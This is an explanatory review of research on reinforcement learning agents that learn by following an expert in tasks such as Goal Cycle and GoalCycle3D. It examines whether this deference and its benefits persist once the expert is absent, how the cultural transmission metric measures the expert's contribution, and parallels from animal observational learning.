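# Whether learned deference to human cues generalises when no human expert is present

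## The question and the setting in which it is studied

Some artificial agents learn to follow an expert, meaning another agent, human or scripted, that performs the same task well and that the learner can watch. Deference is the habit of choosing one's next action based on the expert's visible behaviour instead of one's own estimate or trial and error. Researchers in reinforcement learning mostly study this habit under the names "social learning" and "cultural transmission". They know a fair amount about how it arises, but less about how these agents behave once the expert leaves, or when no expert was ever there.

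In a typical case, a blue avatar controlled by a neural network starts in a small simulated world that it has not encountered before. The world contains several coloured spheres, and touching them in the right cyclic order earns points, but nothing visible reveals the order. The blue avatar meets a red one, the expert, which reproduces the moves of a human player who knew the order. The blue avatar follows it and collects points at sphere after sphere. When the red avatar vanishes, the blue one continues on the same path. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a preprint by a team at the AI company DeepMind, reports this run. A revised version appeared as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* by Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023). Agents from a slightly different training regime, however, stop scoring as soon as the expert disappears.

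### Learning from reward, beside an expert or from recordings

An agent's policy maps what it has observed to a probability for each available action. In these experiments the policy is a neural network. After each step, the environment returns a number called the reward. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Reinforcement learning lets the agent act, then adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

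The agent in the sphere task works under partial observability, which means its observations leave out part of the state of the world. Obstacles block its view and, more importantly, it cannot see which order earns reward. Such an agent needs a memory, and both of the main studies below use an LSTM, a type of network that carries information forward from step to step.

Partial observability also makes the expert's movements useful to the agent. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* includes a short proof of this. If an agent sees everything that determines its reward, stores a separate value for every distinct state, and earns a reward that the expert's behaviour does not affect, then the best action depends only on the state. The agent therefore has no use for the expert's behaviour, and reinforcement learning cannot produce a policy of learning from others.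 The expert's path can be informative only if something relevant is hidden or if the network treats different states as the same, as networks in large, detailed worlds do.

Learning beside a live expert differs from the older and more common practice of training on recorded demonstrations. In behavioural cloning, the simplest form of that practice, someone records pairs of states and actions from an expert performing a chosen task. Supervised learning then minimises −log π(a|s) over those pairs, which pushes the policy π towards assigning a high probability to the expert's action a in state s. A learner beside a live expert gets no such pairs. It sees the expert only from the outside, and only while the expert is in view. Its objective also doesn't reward resemblance to the expert, so training strengthens the habit of following only if following brings reward, and weakens it if following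 brings penalties. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast and adds that an expert for one learner may not be an expert for another.

Behavioural cloning also differs in timing, because the skill passes to the learner during training and is stored in the weights. Bhoopchand and colleagues instead train a general ability to pick up cues (anything in the expert's observable behaviour that shows the learner what to do). The agent then learns the particular order of the spheres from the expert within a single episode, while its weights stay fixed. A cloned policy therefore always runs without its expert, whereas a live learner may never have had to act without one unless its training required it.

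### Goal Cycle and GoalCycle3D

Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built the original task, Goal Cycle, on a 13 by 13 grid. Each episode scatters goal tiles and obstacles at random. The goal tiles all look the same, and an agent sees only a 7 by 7 patch of the grid. The first goal tile it reaches always gives a reward of +1. Every later one gives +1 if it comes next in the hidden order and −1.5 if it does not. A cycle has no fixed starting point, so n goals allow (n − 1)! orders, which is two for three goals and six for four.

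Guessing loses reward on average. An agent on one of three goal tiles that picks one of the other two at random gains 1 half the time and loses 1.5 half the time, for an average loss of 0.25 per guess. With four goals the average loss is about 0.67. A skilled agent with a working memory can recover from a wrong guess, because in the three-goal game one mistake reveals the order and the agent can then earn a reward at every tile. A beginner has not yet learned to use its mistakes, so it experiences only the average loss. Ndousse and colleagues report that error-prone agents learn to avoid every goal after the first.

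An agent that watches an expert loses only time. The successful learners in Goal Cycle waited while the expert tried the tiles and took the penalties, then joined in once the order was clear. The environment also contains a cue to competence, which Ndousse and colleagues modelled on the human tendency to learn from people of high standing. An agent's colour shifts from red towards blue as it collects rewards and returns to red after a penalty, so other agents can see who is doing well.

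When Ndousse and colleagues set the penalty to zero, the learners had no incentive to rely on anyone. They learned solitary policies much like those of the experts, and in a four-goal version of the task they scored about as well as the three-goal experts. Animals similarly turn to social learning mainly when learning alone takes a lot of effort or is dangerous.

GoalCycle3D moves the game into a simulated physical world with bumpy ground. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the worlds are squares between 16 and 37 metres on a side, with tall obstacles that a player must walk around and low ones that it must jump over or crouch under. The agent senses its surroundings through a 14 by 14 grid of simulated laser rays, each of which stops at the first object it hits. Goals are now coloured spheres, but the colours don't indicate the order, because the environment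 samples positions, colours and order anew.

The rules differ from the grid version in two ways. First, every game has two correct orders, a cycle and its reverse, which earn the same reward. An agent that picks an order at random is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, which is one time in three with four spheres and one in twelve with five. Bhoopchand and colleagues never used fewer than four. Having two correct orders also lets an experimenter check whether an agent follows the direction the expert showed it or only scores better when the expert is present. Second, the penalty for a mistake is milder. Entering a wrong sphere gives a reward of −1, and the agent must then continue as if that sphere were its first. Re-entering the sphere it has just left earns nothing.

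Almost all the experts in these studies are programs, so the evidence is mostly about one program following another. In Goal Cycle, the experts are agents that Ndousse and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. They started with a low penalty and raised it in stages, because agents that faced a large penalty from the start never learned the task. These experts are not told the correct order, but they are good at finding it. The experts in GoalCycle3D are hard-coded bots that receive the correct order from the software and follow it using the game engine's navigation system. Human behaviour is used only in testing. One member of the research team, who knew the order, played each test task alone, and the software replayed the recording as a second avatar that the agent could not bump into. Bhoopchand and colleagues accept that a single player from their own team cannot support statistical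 claims about people in general.

### Why following has to be learned

In Goal Cycle, a confusing environment that penalises mistakes, agents did not learn to follow a competent neighbour of their own accord. Ndousse and colleagues trained some agents alone and others alongside experts, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They ran five seeds for each condition, each seed being a separate training run with its own random starting weights and random worlds. None of the five solo seeds solved the task, and neither did any of the five plain PPO seeds that had experts beside them throughout. In all ten, the agents learned to touch one goal, collect the guaranteed +1 and stop.

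Their explanation starts from a simpler example, in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. A novice sees an expert open the door but then fails to reach the goal. Algorithms of PPO's family update the policy along a gradient of the form Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)·Rₜ, where Rₜ is the reward that the learner itself collects after step t. If the learner collected nothing, every term in the sum is zero, and seeing the open door does not change the weights. Q-learning, the other main family, estimates a value for each action in each state and has a similar problem. As long as no reward arrives, all the estimates fall towards zero, and zero is then an acceptable estimate for the open door too. Rewards are less sparse in Goal Cycle, since the first tile always gives one, but the agent receives that reward whether or not it has attended to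 the expert.

Ndousse and colleagues addressed this by adding a second training objective. Extra layers in the network predict the agent's next observation from its current one and its chosen action, and training penalises the average absolute error, (1/T) Σₜ |sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁|, where ŝ is the prediction. A surprising event such as an opening door now produces an error, and hence a gradient, even in an episode without reward. The prediction layers share their visual layers and memory with the policy, so the policy can use whatever the network learns from prediction. Since the expert is one of the things that move, predicting the next frame well requires some grasp of what the expert will do. The agent gets no labels showing which pixels belong to another player. The added loss helps the network pick up the expert's cues but doesn't reward copying, so whether the agent learns to follow those cues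 still depends on the ordinary reward.

With experts present and this prediction loss in place, most seeds scored higher than the experts. The exact count is unclear, because Ndousse and colleagues attribute the majority to the prediction loss in their text, while a figure caption gives four seeds out of five and attributes that number to a variant in which the network only reconstructs its current observation. That variant also helped, though less. Some seeds reached expert level and the others did not learn at all, and five runs are too few to say how often each happens. The solo agents also had the prediction loss and still failed, so the loss did not solve the task by making agents more capable in general, and helped only when experts were present.

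Bhoopchand and colleagues found similar results in three dimensions, using a different learning algorithm and ten seeds per condition. Their version of the added objective, called an attention loss, trains the network to predict the other player's position relative to the agent. Agents trained without this loss ignored the expert and scored zero. Agents trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether and also scored zero. The position data are used only as a training target, so the finished agent takes just its laser rays as input.

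Two later environments suggest that even this recipe works only under fairly particular conditions. In *ColorGrid* (2025), a leader knows which of three colours of block is currently rewarded, and a follower must infer the colour from the leader's movements. The experimenters trained followers beside a fixed leader, without any added loss, and varied the reward for a correct block (+4, +2 or +1) while a wrong one always gave −1. The follower picked up everything when collecting at random gave a positive average reward, and nothing when the average was negative. It often chose the right colour only when the average was zero. A simple script that went for whatever colour the leader had last collected beat all the trained followers, so the leader's behaviour contained enough information to do better. These comparisons rest on a single seed for each trained follower.

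This looks at odds with Goal Cycle, where removing the penalty removed the reason to follow. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a penalty makes following more rewarding than guessing, but also suppresses the early random moves through which a learner might happen to copy the expert and be rewarded. *ColorGrid* similarly suggests that its followers stay inactive because the leader rarely picks up a rewarding block just before the follower happens to pick up another.

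Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, tested the prediction loss in a much larger game, a multi-player relative of Minecraft with 22 achievements to collect, and found no detectable difference. Learners who could not see the experts averaged 15.44 achievements per episode. Learners who could see them averaged 14.44 without the loss and 15.44 with it, all with uncertainties of about 1.3. Ye and colleagues point out that the players seldom stayed within sight of one another, which left few visible neighbours to predict. Rewarding the agents for staying close brought them together, but their scores in the game fell.

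However, the null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts themselves reached only 15.84 achievements. That is hardly more than a learner that never saw them, so even a perfect follower could have gained almost nothing. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, a learner on its own gets stuck at a return of 1, and nearly everything above that has to come from the expert.

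## What counts as deference that survives the expert's absence

To say that learned deference generalises can mean that the disposition to follow persists in new conditions, or that the good results of following persist. Suppose the blue avatar in the sphere task stands still once the expert it was following vanishes, then follows again at once when another expert appears some minutes later. Its disposition has survived the gap, but its good results stopped when the first expert left. Another avatar might also begin by following but then learn to work out the order by trial and error. It would score well with no expert present, but might no longer defer to one who appeared.

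Someone who wants a robot to finish the job after the instructor leaves cares about results, but whether it accepts correction when the instructor returns depends on its disposition to defer. That disposition is harder to observe, because an agent working alone has nobody to follow and so can't show whether it would still defer. To test it, the experimenter has to bring an expert back, preferably one whose behaviour differs from what the agent would do by itself.

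Research on animals has a similar split. Zentall, in *Perspectives on Observational Learning in Animals* (2012), contrasts researchers who study how useful it is to learn from others with those who try to identify the process behind it. In one of his examples, a fish follows another through a small hole in a partition to reach food, and later swims through alone. This shows that the company was useful, but not that the fish learned anything by watching. It may have stayed close to its companion and discovered the hole on the way.

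### Four changes that can remove guidance

If the expert leaves midway, the agent has already seen something useful, and what it does next depends on its memory. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* quotes a condition that the psychologist Bennett Galef set out for animals in 1988: a behaviour that a leader started becomes the follower's own only when stimuli that don't depend on the leader's presence control it. For the blue avatar, those stimuli would be the spheres and its memory of their order.

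If no expert ever appears, an agent has nothing to remember, so a poor score isn't a sign of forgetting. The score should be compared with the best a solitary agent could do, which can be close to what an expert would earn. In GoalCycle3D the network receives its latest reward as an input, and since direction doesn't matter, four spheres allow only three distinct circuits. One wrong entry identifies the right circuit, because it shows that the two spheres involved are opposite each other. An agent that guesses a circuit and then draws this inference has a 2/3 chance of making one mistake and otherwise makes none. Suppose an expert would earn 20 points from 20 entries. A mistake turns a +1 into a −1, so the solitary agent can expect 20 − 2 × 2/3, or about 18.7, if walking distances make no difference. But the agents that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained without an expert never learned to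 do this.

If a worse guide replaces the expert, the agent still has a guide to follow but lacks expert guidance. An agent that keeps deferring then does badly because its deference has carried over to the new guide.

If the expert stays but the task changes, memory can make an agent perform worse. If the correct order changed halfway through an episode and the expert knew the new one, an agent that followed the expert step by step would adjust at once, but an agent that relied on the remembered order would go wrong until it looked at the expert again. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the order stays constant throughout the episode. They also describe a test they did not run, in which the spheres would move when the expert left but their order would stay the same. An agent that had memorised the order of the spheres would pass this test, but one that had memorised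 a route over the ground would fail. So even an agent that performs perfectly after the expert leaves may do so only while everything else stays where it was.

### What an agent may do with no one to follow

An agent whose expert is gone can stop acting, keep doing what the expert showed it, explore alone or look for another guide, but only some of these responses count as deference.

The clearest case of deference that persists is an agent looking for another guide once the expert is gone. How well this works depends on whom it picks. Zentall notes that an account based on the usefulness of social learning predicts that animals will learn more readily from others that are successful, older or related to them. An agent that is selective in this way defers to signs of competence, while one that isn't may follow any other agent, competent or not.

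An agent that continues as shown after the expert leaves is still deferring, but with a delay. The psychologist Albert Bandura, whom Zentall cites, distinguished copying that happens at about the time of observation from deferred imitation, which requires a representation of the behaviour that the observer can retrieve once the model has gone. How deferential such an agent is depends on what would make it stop. If it keeps to the demonstrated order despite repeated penalties, the expert's demonstration still determines its actions. If it tries another order after the first penalty, it was treating the demonstration as evidence and acting on its own estimate all along. The two agents behave identically as long as the demonstration is right.

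An agent that explores alone isn't deferring, even if it learned to explore by following an expert. Deference can be a stage on the way to independent skill, as Bhoopchand and colleagues observed in a simple version of GoalCycle3D, with four spheres in an empty world. After making little progress at first, their agents learned to follow the expert bot, and later to remember the order of the spheres when the bot was away. Eventually they began testing orders for themselves and outscored the bot, which walks to the centre of every sphere although touching the edge is enough.

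Stopping is the hardest response to classify, because agents that stop for different reasons get the same score. One agent may be waiting for a cue, and its readiness to follow when the expert returns would count as deference. Another may have lost the signal that drove its movements. Zentall describes rats that learned to follow a trained rat to food in a T-shaped maze, and he suggests treating the leader as a mere signal, like an arrow or a block of wood on a string. Without that signal, a rat has no reason to turn either way. A third agent may have learned that spheres are dangerous, which has nothing to do with experts.

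Whether stopping is good or bad depends on the penalty for error. Suppose a correct action earns 1, a wrong one loses c, and doing nothing earns 0. An agent that is right with probability p gains p − (1 − p)c on average by acting, which is positive only if p exceeds c/(1 + c). GoalCycle3D's penalty of 1 puts that threshold at 0.5, and Goal Cycle's penalty of 1.5 puts it at 0.6. With a penalty of 99, the agent would need to be right more than 99% of the time.

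This calculation leaves out what an agent learns from its mistakes. In the four-sphere game, where an agent can learn what it needs from one mistake, stopping avoids a single penalty and gives up nearly 19 points, so it is clearly a fault. But Bhoopchand and colleagues say their method also assumes that no action is irreversible. Where a single wrong action can do permanent damage, the agent may learn from it too late, and waiting for the expert may be the best policy available.

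### Measuring what the expert contributed

Bhoopchand and colleagues measure the benefit of an expert with a cultural transmission (CT) metric:

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the expert's total score in an episode of a task the agent did not meet in training. A_full is the agent's score when the expert is present throughout, A_half is its score when the expert is present for only the first half, and A_solo is its score when the expert is never present. Dividing the agent's scores by E makes results comparable between tasks with different possible scores.

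Suppose the expert earns 20 points at a steady rate. An independent agent that scores 12 in all three conditions has a CT of ½ × 0/20 + ½ × 0/20 = 0. A pure follower scores 20 with the expert, 10 when the expert leaves halfway and 0 alone, so its CT is ½ × 20/20 + ½ × 10/20 = 0.75. A follower with perfect recall also scores 0 alone but scores 20 in the other two conditions, so its CT is ½ × 20/20 + ½ × 20/20 = 1.

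A perfect follower with no memory scores 0.75, which shows how heavily the metric weights following. For an agent that scores zero when no expert is ever present, let f be its rate of scoring beside the expert, as a fraction of the expert's own rate, and let r be the same fraction after the expert has left. Then A_full = fE and A_half = (f + r)E/2, and the formula reduces to CT = ¾f + ¼r. An agent that follows at three quarters of the expert's rate and forgets nothing (f = r = 0.75) therefore also scores 0.75. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges that CT does not separate these cases well.

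CT also falls as an agent becomes more capable on its own. A fully competent solo agent scores 20 in every condition, so its CT is 0, but an agent that never moves also has a CT of 0. An agent that follows and remembers perfectly, but can also work out the four-sphere order by itself with an A_solo of 18.7, has a CT of about 0.07. A CT near 0 therefore shows that the expert adds little to the score, but the agent may still follow whenever it can. In the simple four-sphere experiment, CT fell back towards 0 as the agents became independent. The evidence that they had stopped consulting the bot has to come from watching their behaviour, and Bhoopchand and colleagues published recordings for this purpose.

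The subtraction also affects training, because Bhoopchand and colleagues used CT to control task difficulty. They widened the range of a task parameter, such as world size, when CT at the edge of that range exceeded 0.85, and narrowed it when CT fell below 0.75. By the formula above, a perfect follower needs an r of more than 0.4 to exceed 0.85, so following alone isn't enough unless the agent outscores the expert. But an agent that solved its tasks alone wouldn't exceed 0.85 either. In a run that adjusted only world size, the steady supply of new tasks kept CT above 0.7, and the agent never reached the independent stage. In effect, the procedure keeps tasks at a difficulty where agents still need a demonstration. This is a reasonable way to study cultural transmission, but the resulting agents are a poor guide to how independent such agents could become.

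CT is also unsuited to a bad guide, because it works only when E is positive. If the guide scores −10, and the agent copies it perfectly, remembers perfectly and scores 0 alone, both fractions are −10/−10 and CT is 1, the same value as for perfect learning from a good expert.

For tests across many kinds of world, Bhoopchand and colleagues used a simpler normalised score. The expert is present for the first 900 steps of an episode and absent for the other 900. They divide the agent's score over all 1,800 steps by the expert's score over its 900. If the expert earns 10, an agent that follows perfectly and then earns nothing gets 10/10 = 1, and one that follows and remembers perfectly gets 20/10 = 2. For an agent with no solo skill, this score equals f + r, so remembering counts as much as following. However, the score doesn't correct for solo skill.

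The table compares six imaginary agents, again with an expert that earns 20 points per episode.

| Agent | A_full | A_half | A_solo | CT | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully competent alone, ignores the expert | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Follows perfectly, remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers at three quarters of the expert's rate | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
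| Follows and remembers perfectly, helpless alone | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Follows and remembers perfectly, can also find the order alone | 20 | 20 | 18.7 | 0.07 | 2 |

The second and last rows would be hard to tell apart using only CT and the normalised score, even though one agent uses the expert and the other ignores it.

### Telling copying from company

An agent can also get a high CT without copying the expert. It might know how to work out the order by trial and error but start doing so only once another avatar has appeared, then continue after that avatar has left. In the four-sphere game, this agent would score about 18.7 in the full and half conditions and 0 alone, for a CT of 0.93. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* raises this possibility and adopts a remedy from research on animals.

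Psychologists have long had to deal with social effects that don't require the observer to copy an action. The mere presence of another rat can make a rat explore more, so that it discovers a food lever for itself. Zentall calls this social facilitation. A duck may ignore a hole in its pen until it happens to be near another duck escaping through it, which Zentall calls local enhancement.

Experimenters can control for the effects of company and of attention drawn to an object by letting each animal watch one of two ways of doing the same thing. In an experiment with Japanese quail that Zentall describes, a bird could get food by pecking a small metal plate or by stepping on it. Observers later tended to use the same part of the body as the bird they had watched. Company or attention drawn to the plate might explain why a quail operated it at all, but both groups had company and saw the plate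 move in the same way, so neither explains why one group pecked more and the other stepped more.

Richards, Mottley and colleagues (2009), in *Imitative pecking by budgerigars, Melopsittacus undulatus, over a 24 h delay*, used this design to test what remains after the demonstration ends. Their birds watched a video of a budgerigar pushing a stopper into a food box with its beak (pecking) or its foot (stepping). Some birds got access to the stopper straight after each viewing and others a day later. Across both sets, birds that had watched pecking used their beaks in 65% of removals on average, against 29% for birds that had watched stepping. The groups have to be compared with each other rather than with 50%, because one method may be easier. There was no sign that the effect was weaker after a day, but the delayed birds had also watched for much longer, so the experiment can't rule out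 fading.

A second experiment by Richards and colleagues separated copying from stimulation by adding control birds that saw another budgerigar feeding but never saw it remove the stopper. A day after viewing, the birds that had watched stepping were no more likely than the controls to use their feet, but they removed the stopper more often, 28.9 times on average against 24.5. The demonstration had made them more active or more interested in the stopper without passing on the method. Birds that had watched pecking came to favour pecking, although the difference was reliable only in the last of three test sessions. A score that counted only successful removals would have been about the same for both groups of observers.

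The two correct directions in GoalCycle3D allow the same kind of test. The software picks one at random for the expert to demonstrate, and Bhoopchand and colleagues count how many of the agent's complete correct cycles run in that direction. An agent that merely became more active in company would match the expert about half the time, whereas their trained agent matched it every time. Because the count covers only complete correct cycles, an agent that stopped for good when the expert left would score no worse for stopping, so the test has to accompany a measure of performance.

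It is also a less strict test than the one with the quail. Both groups of quail had their attention drawn to the same plate, but the two directions around the spheres lead to different places at different times. While the expert is in view, an agent could match its direction just by heading for wherever the expert has gone. *Testing for imitative and nonimitative social learning in the budgerigar* shows one way to separate a preference for an object from copying what a demonstrator does with it. The budgerigars watched a demonstrator remove one of two coloured stoppers by pulling it up or pushing it down. Given both stoppers, they removed both in the direction they had seen. Moving the spheres as the expert leaves would do something similar in GoalCycle3D, because the order would still match the demonstration but the places would not.

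Whether the agent copies a movement, a place or an order matters less for deference than it does in animal psychology. If the expert's choice of direction determines the agent's, the agent is following the expert's cue. The two-option test can detect this even in an agent that no longer needs help. An agent that can find the order alone may score about the same with an expert beside it. But if it goes round in the expert's direction clearly more than half the time, it is still following the cue.

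## Agents that depend on the expert being there

An agent that trains only beside experts can learn to work alone and then lose that ability as training continues. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues followed this process in one agent in *Learning Social Learning*, a 2020 version of their Goal Cycle paper. The agent trained on three goals, always with experts present and with the prediction loss switched on. At many points during training, they tested it with learning turned off in the training environment, in the same environment without experts, and in a four-goal version with new experts.

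For roughly the first 500,000 episodes, the agent did well alone, mostly by trying tiles for itself. It did badly with four goals, because its method for choosing between two possible orders was little use when there were six. After that, it came to rely on the experts' cues. Its scores alongside experts rose, including in the four-goal version, while its solo score fell. Ndousse and colleagues found that it followed experts when they were present and refrained from exploring when they weren't.

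The agent stopped using a procedure in which it stepped on a second tile, checked whether its own colour had gone back to red, and chose the next tile accordingly. It can't have forgotten the order of the tiles, because even an optimal player has to find the order afresh in every episode, as *Goal cycle environments*, a description of the task by its developer, points out. *Social learning in goal navigation tasks* (2020), by the same developer, had raised the possibility that an agent that scores well beside experts may have a much simpler policy, such as "follow a blue agent", than one that solves the task. Testing the agent alone would help to tell the two policies apart.

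### What refraining costs

Ndousse and colleagues describe refraining from exploration as safe but conservative, given the large penalties that exploring can incur in Goal Cycle. It is safe because an agent that stops after its first tile keeps the guaranteed +1 and can't be penalised. But over a whole episode, an agent that knows how to use the result loses little reward by exploring.

Suppose an agent on its own has just collected its first reward and guesses which tile comes next. The guess loses 0.25 on average but reveals the order, so every later tile gives +1. If there is time for n more tiles after the guess, guessing is worth n − 0.25 on average and refraining is worth 0. Guessing is therefore better if there is time for even one more tile, and refraining is better only if the episode is about to end.

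In an example episode shown in *Goal cycle environments*, a trained agent visits 16 goals without a mistake, for a return of 16. A solitary agent that kept the same pace but had to guess once would average 1 − 0.25 + 14 = 14.75, while one that stopped after its first tile would get 1. With a general penalty p, the guess is worth (1 − p)/2 on average, so at this pace stopping would be better only if p exceeded 29.

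The calculation assumes that the order stays fixed during the episode, that the agent notices and remembers the result of its guess, and that walking carries no penalty except the time it takes. Discounting hardly affects the result, because Ndousse and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.993 per step, and the next rewarded tile would have to come almost 200 steps after the guess to reverse it.

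The assumption that the agent plays perfectly after its guess matters more. If the agent chooses correctly less than about 61% of the time at the 14 later tiles, exploring loses points overall, so it would do better to stop.

Not exploring makes sense for an agent that never learned to use its mistakes, but this agent had once done well alone. It may still have been able to explore but not started, or it may have lost the skill, in which case stopping was the best it could do. Its solo score could fall in either case. An experimenter could tell which had happened by moving the agent onto a second tile and seeing whether it then continued in the right order.

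### Why nothing preserves the solo skill

Let w be the share of training episodes in which no expert appears. Training then tries to maximise

J(π) = (1 − w) · J_social(π) + w · J_solo(π)

where J_social and J_solo are the policy's expected returns with and without experts. If every episode contains an expert, w is 0 and the solo term disappears. Two policies that do equally well beside experts then count as equally good, even if one can solve the task alone and the other would stand still. If the agent's solo behaviour gets worse, no solo episode supplies a gradient to correct it.

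This explains why nothing protected the skill, but not why the agent lost it, since w was also 0 during the first 500,000 episodes, when the agent learned it. Exploring was then the best method the agent had found for earning rewards beside the experts, and it gained its solo skill as a by-product. Later it found a better method, which was to wait for an expert to reveal the order. An agent that guesses straight away expects to lose 1.25 points compared with one that already knows the order, because half the time it turns a +1 into a −1.5. An agent that waits loses only the tiles it could have visited in the meantime. Waiting is better if the agent misses fewer than 1.25 tile visits, and training beside experts then strengthens the habit.

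The same habit probably causes the failure in solo episodes. The agent sees only a small part of the grid, so experts will often be out of view when an ordinary episode starts, and a solo episode looks much the same at first. An agent that has learned to hold back until it sees an expert would then hold back until time runs out. Ndousse and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the behaviour they observed.

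Agents can become dependent on an expert even when exploring carries no penalty. In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Heess and colleagues (2019) put a learner and a scripted teacher in a grid of connected rooms, with a goal in one corner. The teacher always had access to the goal's location. After reaching the goal, it reappeared at a random place and set off again, so the learner had several chances to watch. In the relevant experiments, the learner saw only a window about the size of one room, and it lost only time by searching in the wrong place.

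The learner learned to find the teacher, get as close to it as possible and follow it to the goal. It learned this without a prediction loss, probably because following the teacher led directly to a reward, whereas a beginner in Goal Cycle can collect its first reward while ignoring everyone else. Its final performance was the same whether or not its observations showed the goal, and Borsa and colleagues took this to suggest that it was using only the teacher's behaviour. It still found new goals in a larger, nine-room layout with the teacher's help and no further training.

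Without the teacher, the learner went to a goal if it could see one. Otherwise it waited for the teacher to appear and didn't try to leave the room it had started in. It had no reason to be cautious, because there was no penalty to avoid, and searching the corners would eventually have found the goal. Borsa and colleagues explain that the learner had not retained the layout of an environment it had already crossed with the teacher, mainly because it had never needed to. In a more recent simulation, reported in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), one kind of copier also did worse, once the expert was gone, than agents that had learned alone.

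An agent can learn to wait for a teacher even when waiting gains it very little. In another of Borsa and colleagues' experiments, two fruits looked identical, but one gave +1 and the other −0.1. The teacher couldn't tell them apart either, but after eating one it briefly changed colour to show whether it had chosen well. An agent with a memory that trained alone learned to try a fruit at random and switch if it was the bad one, which earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 on average. An agent that lets the teacher go first can earn the full 1, which is only 0.05 more, before subtracting any loss from the delay. The agents that trained with the teacher still learned to wait for it. This habit can therefore form even where a blind guess has a positive average reward, here +0.45.

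Agents trained beside a teacher do not always come to depend on it. Borsa and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot, first in a small room where only the teacher could see the goal and then in a two-room maze where both could. In the maze, the robot stayed close to the teacher and began reaching the goal much earlier in training than a robot that had learned without one. With the teacher removed, the two robots eventually performed equally well. The teacher and learner could collide in this experiment, which may have made close following less attractive than in the grid experiment.

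An agent also has to learn to follow an expert before it can depend on one. In the Minecraft-like game built by Ye and colleagues, the agents' cultural transmission scores were −0.056 without the prediction loss and −0.010 with it. Both are indistinguishable from zero, so seeing the experts gave the agents no detectable benefit that they could lose when the experts were absent.

Agents in the game can also depend on others without deferring to them. When four learners played together, more than 90% of the time they used crafting tables that others had built. Removing the other players would also remove their tables, so a lower score would be weak evidence about the learners' use of cues. Ye and colleagues avoided this in their expert tests by making the experts invisible while leaving them in the world. Goal Cycle doesn't have this problem, because its experts leave nothing behind that a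 learner could use.

### Training with and without experts

To reduce this dependence, Ndousse and colleagues added solo episodes to the training. After about 500,000 episodes, they continued training the agent with 75% solo episodes (raising w from 0 to 0.75) and 25% beside experts. This agent kept its solo skill, while one that continued to train only beside experts lost it. When experts were present, the two did about equally well in both the three-goal and the four-goal game. The agent with mixed training could therefore explore alone and still use an expert's cues when one was present.

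Its solo score was higher than that of agents that had only trained alone, but this was a low bar because those agents had all learned to stop after the first tile. Still, the result shows that an agent can learn a skill beside experts that solo training at the same penalty did not produce, and keep using it after the experts have gone. The experts would be a tougher comparison, since they had learned to find the order with no better player to follow.

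The curves also come from a single seed. Both versions of the agent share the same first 500,000 episodes, so the experiment compares two continuations of one training run, and the other seeds might have behaved differently. The solo episodes began while the agent could still explore, so they preserved a skill it already had and might not restore one it had lost. Starting with 75% solo episodes might not work either, because a beginner would then mostly meet the conditions that had taught the solo agents to stop. Ndousse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly explore how to combine the two kinds of training.

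Borsa and colleagues withdrew the teacher gradually instead. They hid it from the learner with a probability of 0.25 at first, raised this to 0.5 after 250,000 steps, then to 0.75 and finally to 1. At the end the learner could handle the environment by itself, although Borsa and colleagues give no score for its performance alone.

This schedule makes the learner independent, but by the end w is 1 and the objective no longer includes the social term. Nothing then preserves the habit of following, just as nothing preserved solo skill when w was 0. This doesn't matter if the learner will never meet a teacher again. If it might later be in an unfamiliar building with someone who knows the way, a permanent mixture like the one Ndousse and colleagues used is better, though it requires a continuing supply of episodes with experts.

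Solo practice can help only if the agent can find out for itself what the expert knows. In one experiment in *Social learning in goal navigation tasks*, two experts could see the goal tiles but the novice could not. The novice learned to follow very reliably, but it never reached the experts' level because following was all it could do. Alone, it could have found the invisible tiles only by accident, so more solo episodes would probably have done little to reduce its dependence.

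### New surroundings with new experts

Agents that had learned to follow experts were helpless alone, but their habit of following carried over well to tasks they had not trained on. Ndousse and colleagues tested agents that had trained beside experts in the three-goal game in three new environments, each with experts that had mastered it. The first was the four-goal version of Goal Cycle. The second was Four Rooms, a 17 by 17 grid divided by walls, with a single goal in one of 16 corner tiles and a reward that falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the episode. The third was a maze on a 19 by 19 grid. The agents had probably seen no walls like these while training.

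In all three environments, the followers easily outscored agents that had trained alone. They also outscored agents trained by behavioural cloning, which did worse than the original three-goal experts in every environment. In some cases the followers beat the experts they had first learned from. Those experts did moderately well in Four Rooms but poorly in the maze, and with four goals they scored far below zero because they kept entering tiles in the wrong order.

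Finding the order of four goals is hard even for a perfect player acting alone. With six possible orders, the best strategy makes an average of 1.5 mistakes per episode. Each mistake turns a +1 into a −1.5, so the player loses 3.75 points on average. An agent that can watch another player find the order avoids that loss, and it doesn't need to know how many orders there are. This helps to explain why following transferred better than the three-goal experts' own skill. The followers still did better than the agents they were compared with when Ndousse and colleagues added two randomly moving agents to the maze alongside the experts.

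The 2020 version of the paper averages only the best three of five seeds in these tests, so its scores show how well successful followers perform but not how often training produces one. The later version adds the maze and shows each seed's result separately, and the followers still have an advantage.

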